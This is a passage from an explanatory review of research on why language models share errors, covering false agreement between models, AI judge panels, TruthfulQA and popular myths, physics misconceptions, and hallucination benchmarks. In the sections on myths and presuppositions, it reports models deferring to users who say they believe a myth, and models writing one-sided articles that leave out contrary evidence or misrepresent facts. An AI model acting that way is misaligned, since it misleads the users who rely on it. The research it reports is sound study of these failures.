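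This can happen because about half of the false agreement came from the formula's p1p2 term, which depends only on accuracy, and the cross-family pairs included some less accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues removed this imbalance by keeping only families with more than one model. One type of probe then showed no difference in false agreement, and the other showed an advantage of about one percentage point, which disappeared among models of similar size. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to how well a particular pair will work. On average, the weaker probe in a pair exposed about two-fifths of the better probe's errors.

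Probes had less false agreement than the models' own answers, at 9.1% against 13.3% once both gave "true" equally often. The probes' rate was lower because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

Other results on model families are mixed. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Choosing models from different families may help, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

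### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All of these measures require knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't. It gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error.

Suppose the two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check detects six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the check misses the shared error. The check therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor.

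For the models' own answers, the check found 71–98% of false agreements, but many models were biased towards saying yes. With that bias removed, it found 30–78%. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what both models accepted was false, and the check could show that 2–11% was false without using labels.

The check is weakest on misconceptions that models hold consistently. Two models will both pass if they accept that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and reject the claim that it doesn't. Without labels, a researcher can't distinguish this shared mistake from agreement on the truth.

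### Forecasts and panels of judges

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models' forecasting errors, which look much higher than the others. The study asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. It defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations averaged 0.77, which the study compares with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

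This comparison is less striking than it appears because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and scatter their guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Both will usually guess too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. If half the answers are yes, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86 even though their guesses are unrelated. The 0.77 figure therefore can't be used in the false agreement formula, and it is comparable with the human figures only if the earlier research calculated them in the same way. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared error.

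Correlated errors also limit what a larger group of models can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a standard formula for n judges:

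effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

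People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors are debatable. Kohli looked separately at the 179 items on which at least 80% of people gave the same answer, and the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the figure to 1.9. By the same formula, ten human answers were worth 5.8 votes, though that estimate treats people as interchangeable.

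A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. Hossain and colleagues point out that the number of effective votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, but on two similar tasks the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. In *SynthAVE*, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet together they did better than any one of them.

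A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models answer correctly. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, so the co-failure rate, the share that every model got wrong, was 1.6%. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

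## Do current models still repeat popular misconceptions?

When a user asks directly about a famous myth, current models usually reject it. Models from 2021 often repeated it, and the larger ones did so more. Current models can still repeat a misconception when few people have published a refutation, when the user writes in a language with little text online, or when the user asks a question that presupposes the myth.

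### What TruthfulQA found in 2021

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely. They tested these on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 that they expected to fool some people and models, without testing them on GPT-3.

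An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, was truthful on 94%. The filtering put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but it did poorly on the unfiltered questions too. With the standard prompt, its average truth score (from 0 to 1) was 0.28 on those questions and 0.21 on the whole set.

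Larger models generally did worse. These are the results for GPT-3 with the standard prompt:

| Parameters | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |

The larger models gave about as many answers that were both truthful and informative as the smaller ones, but far fewer uninformative answers and more false ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones. It raised the largest model's truthful answers from 20% to 58%, but answers that were both truthful and informative rose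 only from 18% to 21%.

Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not evade, so evasion does not fully explain their lower scores. The style of the questions does not fully explain them either, because larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-J, which had a different training set and was not used to choose the questions, did worse than smaller related models, as did the largest GPT-3. This was an early sign that separately trained models share misconceptions.

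### How the trend reversed

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, and truthfulness stopped declining with size and began to rise among the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind (Gopher) and OpenAI (InstructGPT). Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and without that training the decline returned. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on people's preferences, and DeepMind had filtered Gopher's pretraining data more heavily for high-quality sources. But progress looked slow. On a straight-line projection, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would have scored only 48% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 95% for people.

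Progress was faster than that, as Lin and colleagues had expected. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one true and one false answer to each question. Evans and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was probably close to human level on it. The most capable models now tended to score highest, and even models without post-training seemed to improve with size. But models without post-training scored well below chat models of the same general ability, which suggests that post-training makes models much more likely to reject myths.

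Newer models also do well on direct questions. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 judged between 95% and almost 100% of false claims to be false, depending on their difficulty. After one round of fabricated evidence, the share fell to 39% for the hardest claims.

### Problems with the test

A model can score well on TruthfulQA without knowing much. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong answers were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could rule them all out. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a test-taker using simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. The version with two answers was a response to this problem. Evans and colleagues doubt that models had been exploiting it, since nearly all models scored higher with only two answers. That is weak evidence, because guessing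 alone scores 50% with two answers and only 20% with five.

The new version also has a shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and number of negative words. It told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, again without the questions. The count of negative words helped most, probably because the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial.

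For comparison, the top score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3 8B. That is a small model, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. Namjoo and colleagues then removed the answer pairs that most revealed which answer was correct, which left 476 of 790 and cut the classifier's accuracy to 52%. Fourteen open-weight models, most of them small, ranked in much the same order on the reduced set as on the full one, so the shortcut does not seem to determine which models rank highest.

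Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that the test no longer separates good models from better ones because its questions have leaked into training data. A model that has memorised the answers would pass without being any less likely to repeat other myths.

Bang and colleagues also dispute some of the official answers. One is that "WIKI" does not stand for anything, and Llama 3.1 lost credit for explaining that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". Another is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which was wrong for a while after Thailand decriminalised it. They estimate that more than 200 answers marked wrong by the multiple-choice scoring could have been correct. In 2021, two outside checkers disagreed with only 6–7% of the official answers. The *HalluLens* team worked mainly at Meta, which makes Llama, but anyone can check the examples.

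A different criticism is that TruthfulQA mostly measures general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each chat model. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores correlated with this score at 0.81, while the ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Evans and colleagues partly accept the point. Rejecting a myth takes both knowledge and a tendency to use it, and if every company had trained that tendency into its models after pretraining, the models would differ mainly in knowledge. The criticism matters a lot to anyone who uses TruthfulQA to measure safety, but less for shared misconceptions, because the correlation still means that more capable models repeat fewer of these myths.

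### Fifty psychology myths

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on 50 myths from a 2009 book that debunks them, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. The models had to answer "true" or "false" and then explain. With neutral wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The two human groups used for comparison had accepted 51% and 63%.

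The gap is large, but the test is easy to pass. All 50 statements count as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. A few statements are debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people. Since 8% is only four statements, one or two debatable ones could account for much of what the best models got wrong.

Koopman and Zuccon also put "I truly believe" or "I'm very sceptical of" before each myth. In general, the models accepted the most myths after "I truly believe" and the fewest after the sceptical phrase, though the difference was much smaller when the models also had a document from a search. Some of the effect may come from the grammar, since "I truly believe" turns the myth into a statement about the user, which a model could reasonably call true. The rest looks like deference to the user, so the rates of 8–24% apply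 only to users who give no hint of what they think.

### Why famous myths faded

The most likely explanation is that famous myths have many published refutations and that post-training rewards models for using them. For example, TruthfulQA cites Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions for its correct answer about knuckle-cracking, and most web corpora probably contain that page.

Models do seem to contain the information needed to refute the myths. When Koopman and Zuccon asked them to explain why each claim was a myth and then gave the explanations back to them, GPT-4o accepted 8% of the myths and the other three models accepted none. But the request had already told them that each claim was a myth, so their answers may simply reflect that.

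Pretraining alone may not stop models from repeating misconceptions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that first shows a model obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then asks about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that goes by what sounds true will do badly. As pretraining went on, models switched between going by what was true and what sounded true, rather than improving steadily. This fits the gap that Evans and colleagues found between chat models and models without post-training.

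The reason the models rarely accept the myths is unproven. Koopman and Zuccon say the models may have seen more text refuting the myths than supporting them, or the low acceptance may emerge in some other way, but companies disclose too little to tell which. They suggest further pretraining of OLMo 2, a fully open model, on text that supports or refutes chosen myths.

A stricter test would be to train two models from scratch on the same corpus, but with every refutation of certain myths removed from one model's copy. Both would then get the same post-training, with no mention of those myths. If the refutations matter, the model trained without them should accept the myths much more often. If post-training mainly trains models to reject anything that sounds like a myth, both should reject these myths, but also surprising truths like the one about Mercury. The myths would have to be absent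 from published tests, so that neither model could have memorised the answers.

### Myths with few refutations

If this explanation is right, models should do worse on myths that fewer people have debunked. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) report such a pattern for autism. They tested May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on a list of myths and facts. The models did well on widely debunked myths, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. They did worse on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives, such as the claim that their repetitive behaviours serve no purpose.

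The study is weak support. Its main claim is that the models made more errors than people, whose error rate it gives as 36.2%. But in its item-by-item results, people accepted the myths 22% of the time on average and failed to endorse the facts 28% of the time, and any average of those two figures would be well below 36.2%. The study gives no item-by-item results for the models.

### Myths in less-used languages

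A refutation in English may not help a user who asks in another language. *Uhura* (2024) translated TruthfulQA questions into six African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu. One question asks what colours dogs see, and the accepted answer is yellow, blue, brown and grey. According to *KatotohananQA* (2025), a Filipino version of TruthfulQA, models made more false claims in these six languages than in English. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu et al., 2025) compared English with Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Models were most truthful in English and least truthful in Basque, which has the least text of the five, but the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected.

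These results are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. The tests also use translations of questions that Lin and colleagues wrote in English. They can show whether a model still rejects an English speaker's misconception when the question is in Hausa, but they can't detect a myth that circulates only among Hausa speakers. Such a myth probably has fewer written refutations for a model to learn from.

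### Myths that a question takes for granted

The TruthfulQA question "Why shouldn't you sit close to the television?" presupposes that sitting close is harmful. The largest GPT-3 model answered that it can damage your eyes. To answer well, a model has to reject that assumption, even though the user didn't ask whether it was true.

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested three models with 1,104 German questions about political events that never happened. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke at the rival Christian Democrats' conference. GPT-4o rejected the false assumption 84% of the time, Llama 3 8B 16% and Mistral 7B 2%. The last two models are small, and the events were invented, so the study measures how readily a model accepts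 a user's false assumption more than what it learned from the web.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested newer models on real misinformation in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They collected about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each claim into five requests, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with evidence. In December 2025 they put these requests to six models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

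Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the highest. GPT-5 Mini failed to challenge 32%. When the requests were most insistent, the models failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2–11% and made the models more decisive, including when they were wrong.

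These rates probably overstate how many false beliefs the models hold. About 80% of the claims came from a game that rewards players for writing misleading claims, so most are not popular myths. A model that writes a one-sided article on request may also be following instructions. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims, along with the reasoning behind them. In 43% of cases the model had selected supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts, so in at least some of those cases it could have corrected the user.

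The same thing could happen between an agent and its advisor. An agent that believes a myth is likely to build it into its request, for instance by asking how to limit the eye damage from sitting near a screen. The advisor might reject the myth if asked whether it was true, but answer this request without correcting it. Asking first whether the myth is true should help, though an agent that doesn't doubt it has little reason to ask.

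Some models have become much better at challenging nonsensical premises. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from all companies used to accept such premises at least half the time. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude models began to push back against more than 70% of them, and later more than 90%, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to object. The current version of the test, *BullshitBench*, has 100 prompts on software, finance, law, medicine and physics, with made-up premises such as plausible-sounding frameworks that do not exist. Three AI models grade the answers. A popular myth could be harder for a model to catch than a made-up premise, because the myth appears many times in the training data, written by people who believed it.

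## Do models make the same physics and science mistakes as students?

Early chatbots often gave wrong answers that physics teachers recognised from their own students. Models from late 2025 do much better on similar questions, and most of their failures in a 2026 test came from misreading pictures, not from the false beliefs about physics that students commonly hold.

### Tests made from students' mistakes

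A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of the basic ideas in a subject, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question test on force and motion. About half of its questions come from an earlier test, whose developers drew on students' answers to open-ended questions, according to PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer introduced the test in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992) and matched its wrong options to 28 misconceptions.

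One of these is the belief that motion needs a continuing force. Suppose a player hits a puck, which then slides across frictionless ice. Newton's first law predicts that it will keep the same speed and direction, because the only two forces on it, its weight and the upward push of the ice, cancel out. Many students add a forward force, which they think the puck got from the stick and still carries. Scholars before Galileo called this impetus. The belief fits everyday experience because real pucks slow down as if this force were running out, though the cause is friction.

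The same way of thinking leads to other errors. Suppose the puck is sliding east at 3 metres per second, and someone gives it a kick that would send a stationary puck north at 4 metres per second. The puck keeps its eastward motion and gains the northward motion, so it moves diagonally at √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres per second. A student who thinks the latest force determines the motion will predict that the puck goes due north, and one who adds the speeds as ordinary numbers will get 7 metres per second.

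Ordinary teaching changes these beliefs very little. In a conventional course at Arizona State University, the average score rose only from 52% to 63%. Hestenes also interviewed 16 physics graduate students, and two still believed in impetus.

### What the first chatbots got wrong

Kortemeyer gave the test to ChatGPT in January 2023 (*Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, 2023). It scored 18 out of 30, about the level of a student who has just grasped the basics. Several of its errors involved impetus. More than once, ChatGPT assumed that an object moves in the direction of a new force, however it was moving before. It also assumed that an object returns to its original motion when the force stops.

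Wheeler and Scherr (2023) found in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics* that the chatbot's answers often used the right theory but applied it wrongly, with many of the same misconceptions as students. A longer version by Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, also covers chemistry and gives ChatGPT's average score on the Force Concept Inventory as 51%. On a question like the one about the kicked puck, ChatGPT added the two speeds as ordinary numbers. On a chemistry question, it correctly stated that adding water to a sugar solution lowers the concentration, but then concluded that a half-litre sample would contain as many sugar molecules as before.

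Some of ChatGPT's errors were unlike a student's. It treated a rocket firing its engine sideways as if the rocket were in orbit, perhaps because so many rocket questions are about orbits. It also scored 88% on Newton's third law, one of the ideas students are slowest to accept, though the test has only four questions on it. Wheeler and colleagues illustrated the resemblance to students with examples but did not count how often ChatGPT chose students' most common wrong answer.

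Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, ran a much larger test on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They used 54 inventories in up to 35 languages and submitted each question three times as a screenshot. GPT-4o averaged 71% in English and beat the published undergraduate averages in about 69% of comparisons. On the Force Concept Inventory, its scores ranged from 74% in Polish and Portuguese to 20% in Punjabi, which is no better than guessing.

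When GPT-4o got a question wrong all three times, it chose the same wrong option each time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. When all three English answers to a question were wrong, only 18% of its answers in other languages were right. Kortemeyer and colleagues did not check whether students prefer the same wrong options.

### Why old tests can't separate understanding from recall

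Hestenes and colleagues printed the whole Force Concept Inventory in their 1992 article, and teachers have discussed it ever since. A model that answers correctly may have worked out the physics or learned the answer from a page about the test. Kortemeyer tried to check this by changing the scenario and the order of the options in one question. ChatGPT still got it right, but one question is too few to rule out recall. Kortemeyer and colleagues think that the less popular inventories are less likely to be in the training data and that answer keys usually appear separately from the questions, but outsiders can't check what OpenAI's data included.

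Newer results on old material have the same problem. Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026), in *AI is ready, but are the students?*, gave GPT-5 a 1994 test on graphs of motion. It scored 84%, up from 43% for GPT-4, but on one question accuracy fell from 82% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs in the answer options. It probably hadn't memorised the answer to that question, since it would then not have needed to read the graphs. Its other answers could still be a mixture of recall and reasoning.

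Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 96% of text-only problems from a popular textbook but 79% of those with images. GPT-4o had a larger gap, correctly answering 81% of text-only questions and 49% of those that required reading an image.

A wrong answer can also be ambiguous, because a model may choose a misconception after learning physics from people who held it or after reading teaching material that describes it as an error. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers, the best model picked the most common wrong option 50.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. So models have some ability to identify the mistakes students make, which is different from making those mistakes themselves.

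### A test the models had not seen

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided the recall problem by using a new 21-question test that was not yet online. The test covers a standard textbook topic, the relativity of Galileo and Newton, which describes how motion looks to moving observers. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers submitted each question 30 times to each of three models and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year physics students.

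| Who took the test | Average accuracy | Questions with accuracy below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 5 |
| Students | 62% | 7 |

GPT-5.2's score understates what it can do because the researchers tested it with step-by-step reasoning off. They wanted to use the same randomness setting for all three models, and OpenAI lets users choose that setting only when reasoning is off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored 85–86%.

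The models had to describe the picture, reason about the physics and then choose an answer, so the researchers could see where each response went wrong. Most failures began with the picture. In one question, Roberto is sitting on a bridge while Alice passes by on a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. The task is to work out how fast the drone moves from Alice's point of view. If the boat travels at 3 metres per second and the drone at 4, Alice sees the drone move at 5, by the same calculation as for the puck. Whatever the speeds, Alice always sees the drone move faster than Roberto does.

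About 85% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong all 30 times, answering that the speeds were needed. It had misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly along the river. Its answer would be correct in that case, because a drone moving partly in the boat's direction could look faster or slower to Alice depending on the speeds. Turning on reasoning barely helped.

Reasoning did fix errors in the physics itself. On a question about a pendulum in free fall, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 60% to 100%. GPT-5.2 failed another question because the English translation used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in Einstein's relativity. Replacing it with "attached" raised accuracy from 3% to 80%. This error probably came from training text, but first-year students don't tend to make it.

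Each model tended to settle on one wrong option, while the students' wrong answers were more spread out. Tufino and colleagues treat this as a difference in how models and students go wrong, but some of it comes from how the two groups were compared. Running one model 30 times is more like asking one student 30 times than asking 30 students. Their statistical test also included correct answers, so a more accurate group would look more concentrated even if its wrong answers were just as spread out.

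Which wrong option a model chooses is better evidence of whether it makes the same mistakes as students. GPT-5.2 missed 11 of the questions at least once. Its most common wrong option matched the students' on only four of them, and it usually answered those four correctly.

The models sometimes shared a mistake that was not a popular misconception among students. All three models made errors on four questions, and on three of those they most often chose the same wrong option. Only one of those three options was also the students' most common wrong answer. On one question, Gemini 3 Pro chose the same wrong option in 87% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 47%, although they come from different companies. The numbers are small, and Gemini 3 Flash made only one or two errors on each of the three questions.

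Another model could have corrected many of these errors. Gemini 3 Flash answered the drone question correctly 93% of the time, so it would have been a good advisor to GPT-5.2 if it could see the drawing. Given only GPT-5.2's description, Flash would have relied on the same misreading. All three models are now about a year old, and newer ones may read such drawings better.

### Why another study found student-like errors

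By contrast, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, found that when a model chose a wrong letter, it matched the students' most common wrong option 49–59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 four-option questions in physics, biology, mathematics and other subjects, each with answers from at least 50 students.

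The match was weaker, at 39–44%, when Liu and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each option's text without showing it the other options. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from comparing the options side by side, as students do. As with the general benchmarks, people and models can both choose a wrong option simply because it looks plausible.

The two studies can both be right because the models they tested could make different kinds of errors. The Llama and Qwen models in the 2025 study process only text, so they could not misread a drawing. Their errors had to come from the wording, the subject or the options, which can also mislead students. In the relativity test, the models got most of the physics right, and the drawings caused most of the remaining errors. The drone question and one about liquid on a slope account for about a third of GPT-5.2's wrong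 answers with reasoning off.

Better models outgrowing students' mistakes is probably not the whole explanation for the difference. The largest Qwen model made 435 errors and the smallest made 1,781, but when the largest was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer slightly more often (59% against 52%). Even so, 41% of the largest model's errors did not match the students' most common ones.

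A text-only version of the relativity test, with accurate descriptions in place of the drawings, would help settle the question. If the same models still made errors, researchers could see whether those errors were closer to the students'. The new version would have to stay offline until testing was over.

### Errors that textbooks repeat

The people who are supposed to correct misconceptions sometimes teach them. In a common explanation of lift, many wings are more curved on top, so air has farther to travel over the wing than under it. The explanation assumes that two neighbouring parcels of air that separate at the front of the wing meet again at the back, so the upper one has to move faster. By Bernoulli's principle, faster air has lower pressure, and this pressure difference lifts the wing. *On the Origins and Relevance of the Equal Transit Time Fallacy* (2021) calls this the equal-transit-time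 account.

Air does move faster over the top of the wing, but nothing requires the upper and lower parcels to meet again. *Clearing certain misconception in the common explanations of the aerodynamic lift* (2018) explains that the upper parcel moves so much faster that they never do.

A rough calculation also shows that the account predicts too little lift. Take a 1,100-kilogram aircraft with 16 square metres of wing, flying at 60 metres per second, and suppose the path over the wing is 2% longer than the path under it. Equal transit times would make the air above the wing move 2% faster, at 61.2 metres per second. With an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the pressure difference is ½ × 1.2 × (61.2² − 60²), or about 87 pascals. The aircraft needs a difference of about 670 pascals to stay up, nearly eight times as much.

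An early version of ChatGPT repeated this account. In an exchange published in the magazine Aerospace America, the engineer Paul Bevilaqua asked the chatbot how a wing generates lift. It answered that air going over the top has farther to travel and "as a result" moves faster. The longer path implies a higher speed only if the air above and below the wing takes the same time to pass it, an assumption the answer doesn't state.

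A single answer from an early chatbot does not show whether current models still make this mistake. A current model would probably reject the claim if asked whether the two parcels meet again, as it would other widely debunked myths. Asking it to explain lift to a child would be a harder test, because it might imitate simple explanations that contain the error. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) provides a ready-made set of questions on flight, though models may have seen it in training.

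Medicine has a similar problem with discredited beliefs about race. Doctors used to estimate kidney function with formulas that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test values, which could delay their treatment. In 2021 an American task force recommended a formula that leaves out race, but the older ones remain in many papers and teaching materials. For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. All four repeated discredited race-based claims in some of their answers, including claims about kidney function and lung capacity. This is evidence of a shared error in 2023, but those chatbots are several generations old, so we can't tell from the study how often current models make it.

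## Why do models miss the same rare facts and invent the same answers?

A model can be wrong about a fact that nobody has misstated, because few pages mention it. Models from different companies tend to miss the same rare facts, since a fact that is rare in one web corpus is usually rare in the others. They often invent different answers, but when they choose from a list of options, they can settle on the same invented answer much more often than chance would produce.

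### Why rare facts are hard to learn

Each document that states a fact adjusts the model a little, so a fact in 10,000 documents has far more influence than a fact in ten. A model can infer some rare facts from related ones, such as that a poet with an Italian name was probably born in Italy, but not facts like the poet's birthday.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured this effect in models of the time in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each trivia question, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BigScience's open model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

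The count is rough, since only a third of the documents in a checked sample contained enough to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons, but people who could read the relevant background text did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues got stronger evidence from a retraining experiment. They trained one model on C4 and another on a copy of C4 with all documents relevant to a sample of questions removed. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few.

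Mallen and colleagues, who introduced the PopQA test in 2022, measured a subject's popularity on Wikipedia instead of counting documents. Like Kandpal and colleagues, they found that models were more accurate about subjects that appear more often.

Larger models learned more rare facts, but the improvement with size was slow. If the trend across BLOOM models continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This projection assumes that only model size changes.

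To see whether different training data would help, Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had in five corpora: C4, the Pile, OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the English part of BLOOM's training data. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Swapping one of these corpora for another would therefore leave a model with much the same gaps.

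This result is less certain for the rarest facts. Most of the questions were about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, and the researchers discarded questions with none. If only one or two pages state a fact, one company's crawler may find them while another's misses them.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

A model that lacks a fact can guess or say that it doesn't know, and only a guess can mislead. Newer tests of rare facts count the two separately. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 short questions, such as which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, including one that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Its instructions tell models that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

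AA-Omniscience has two scores besides accuracy. The index is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its index is 50 and its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses are false.

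The latest scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy. The table compares some of these scores with results from 2025.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA Verified (2025) | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA Verified (2025) | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | SimpleQA Verified (2025) | 19% | 16% | 65% |
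| GPT-5 | AA-Omniscience (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | AA-Omniscience (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

For AA-Omniscience, the wrong and abstained shares are calculated from each model's published scores, and "abstained" includes a few partly correct answers. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

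Models now answer many more questions about rare facts correctly than they did a year ago. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the best accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 67% in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1. But a more accurate model does not always give fewer wrong answers. Compared with its predecessor, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 answered about two percentage points more of those questions correctly and about two points more incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but only about a fifth as many wrong ones.

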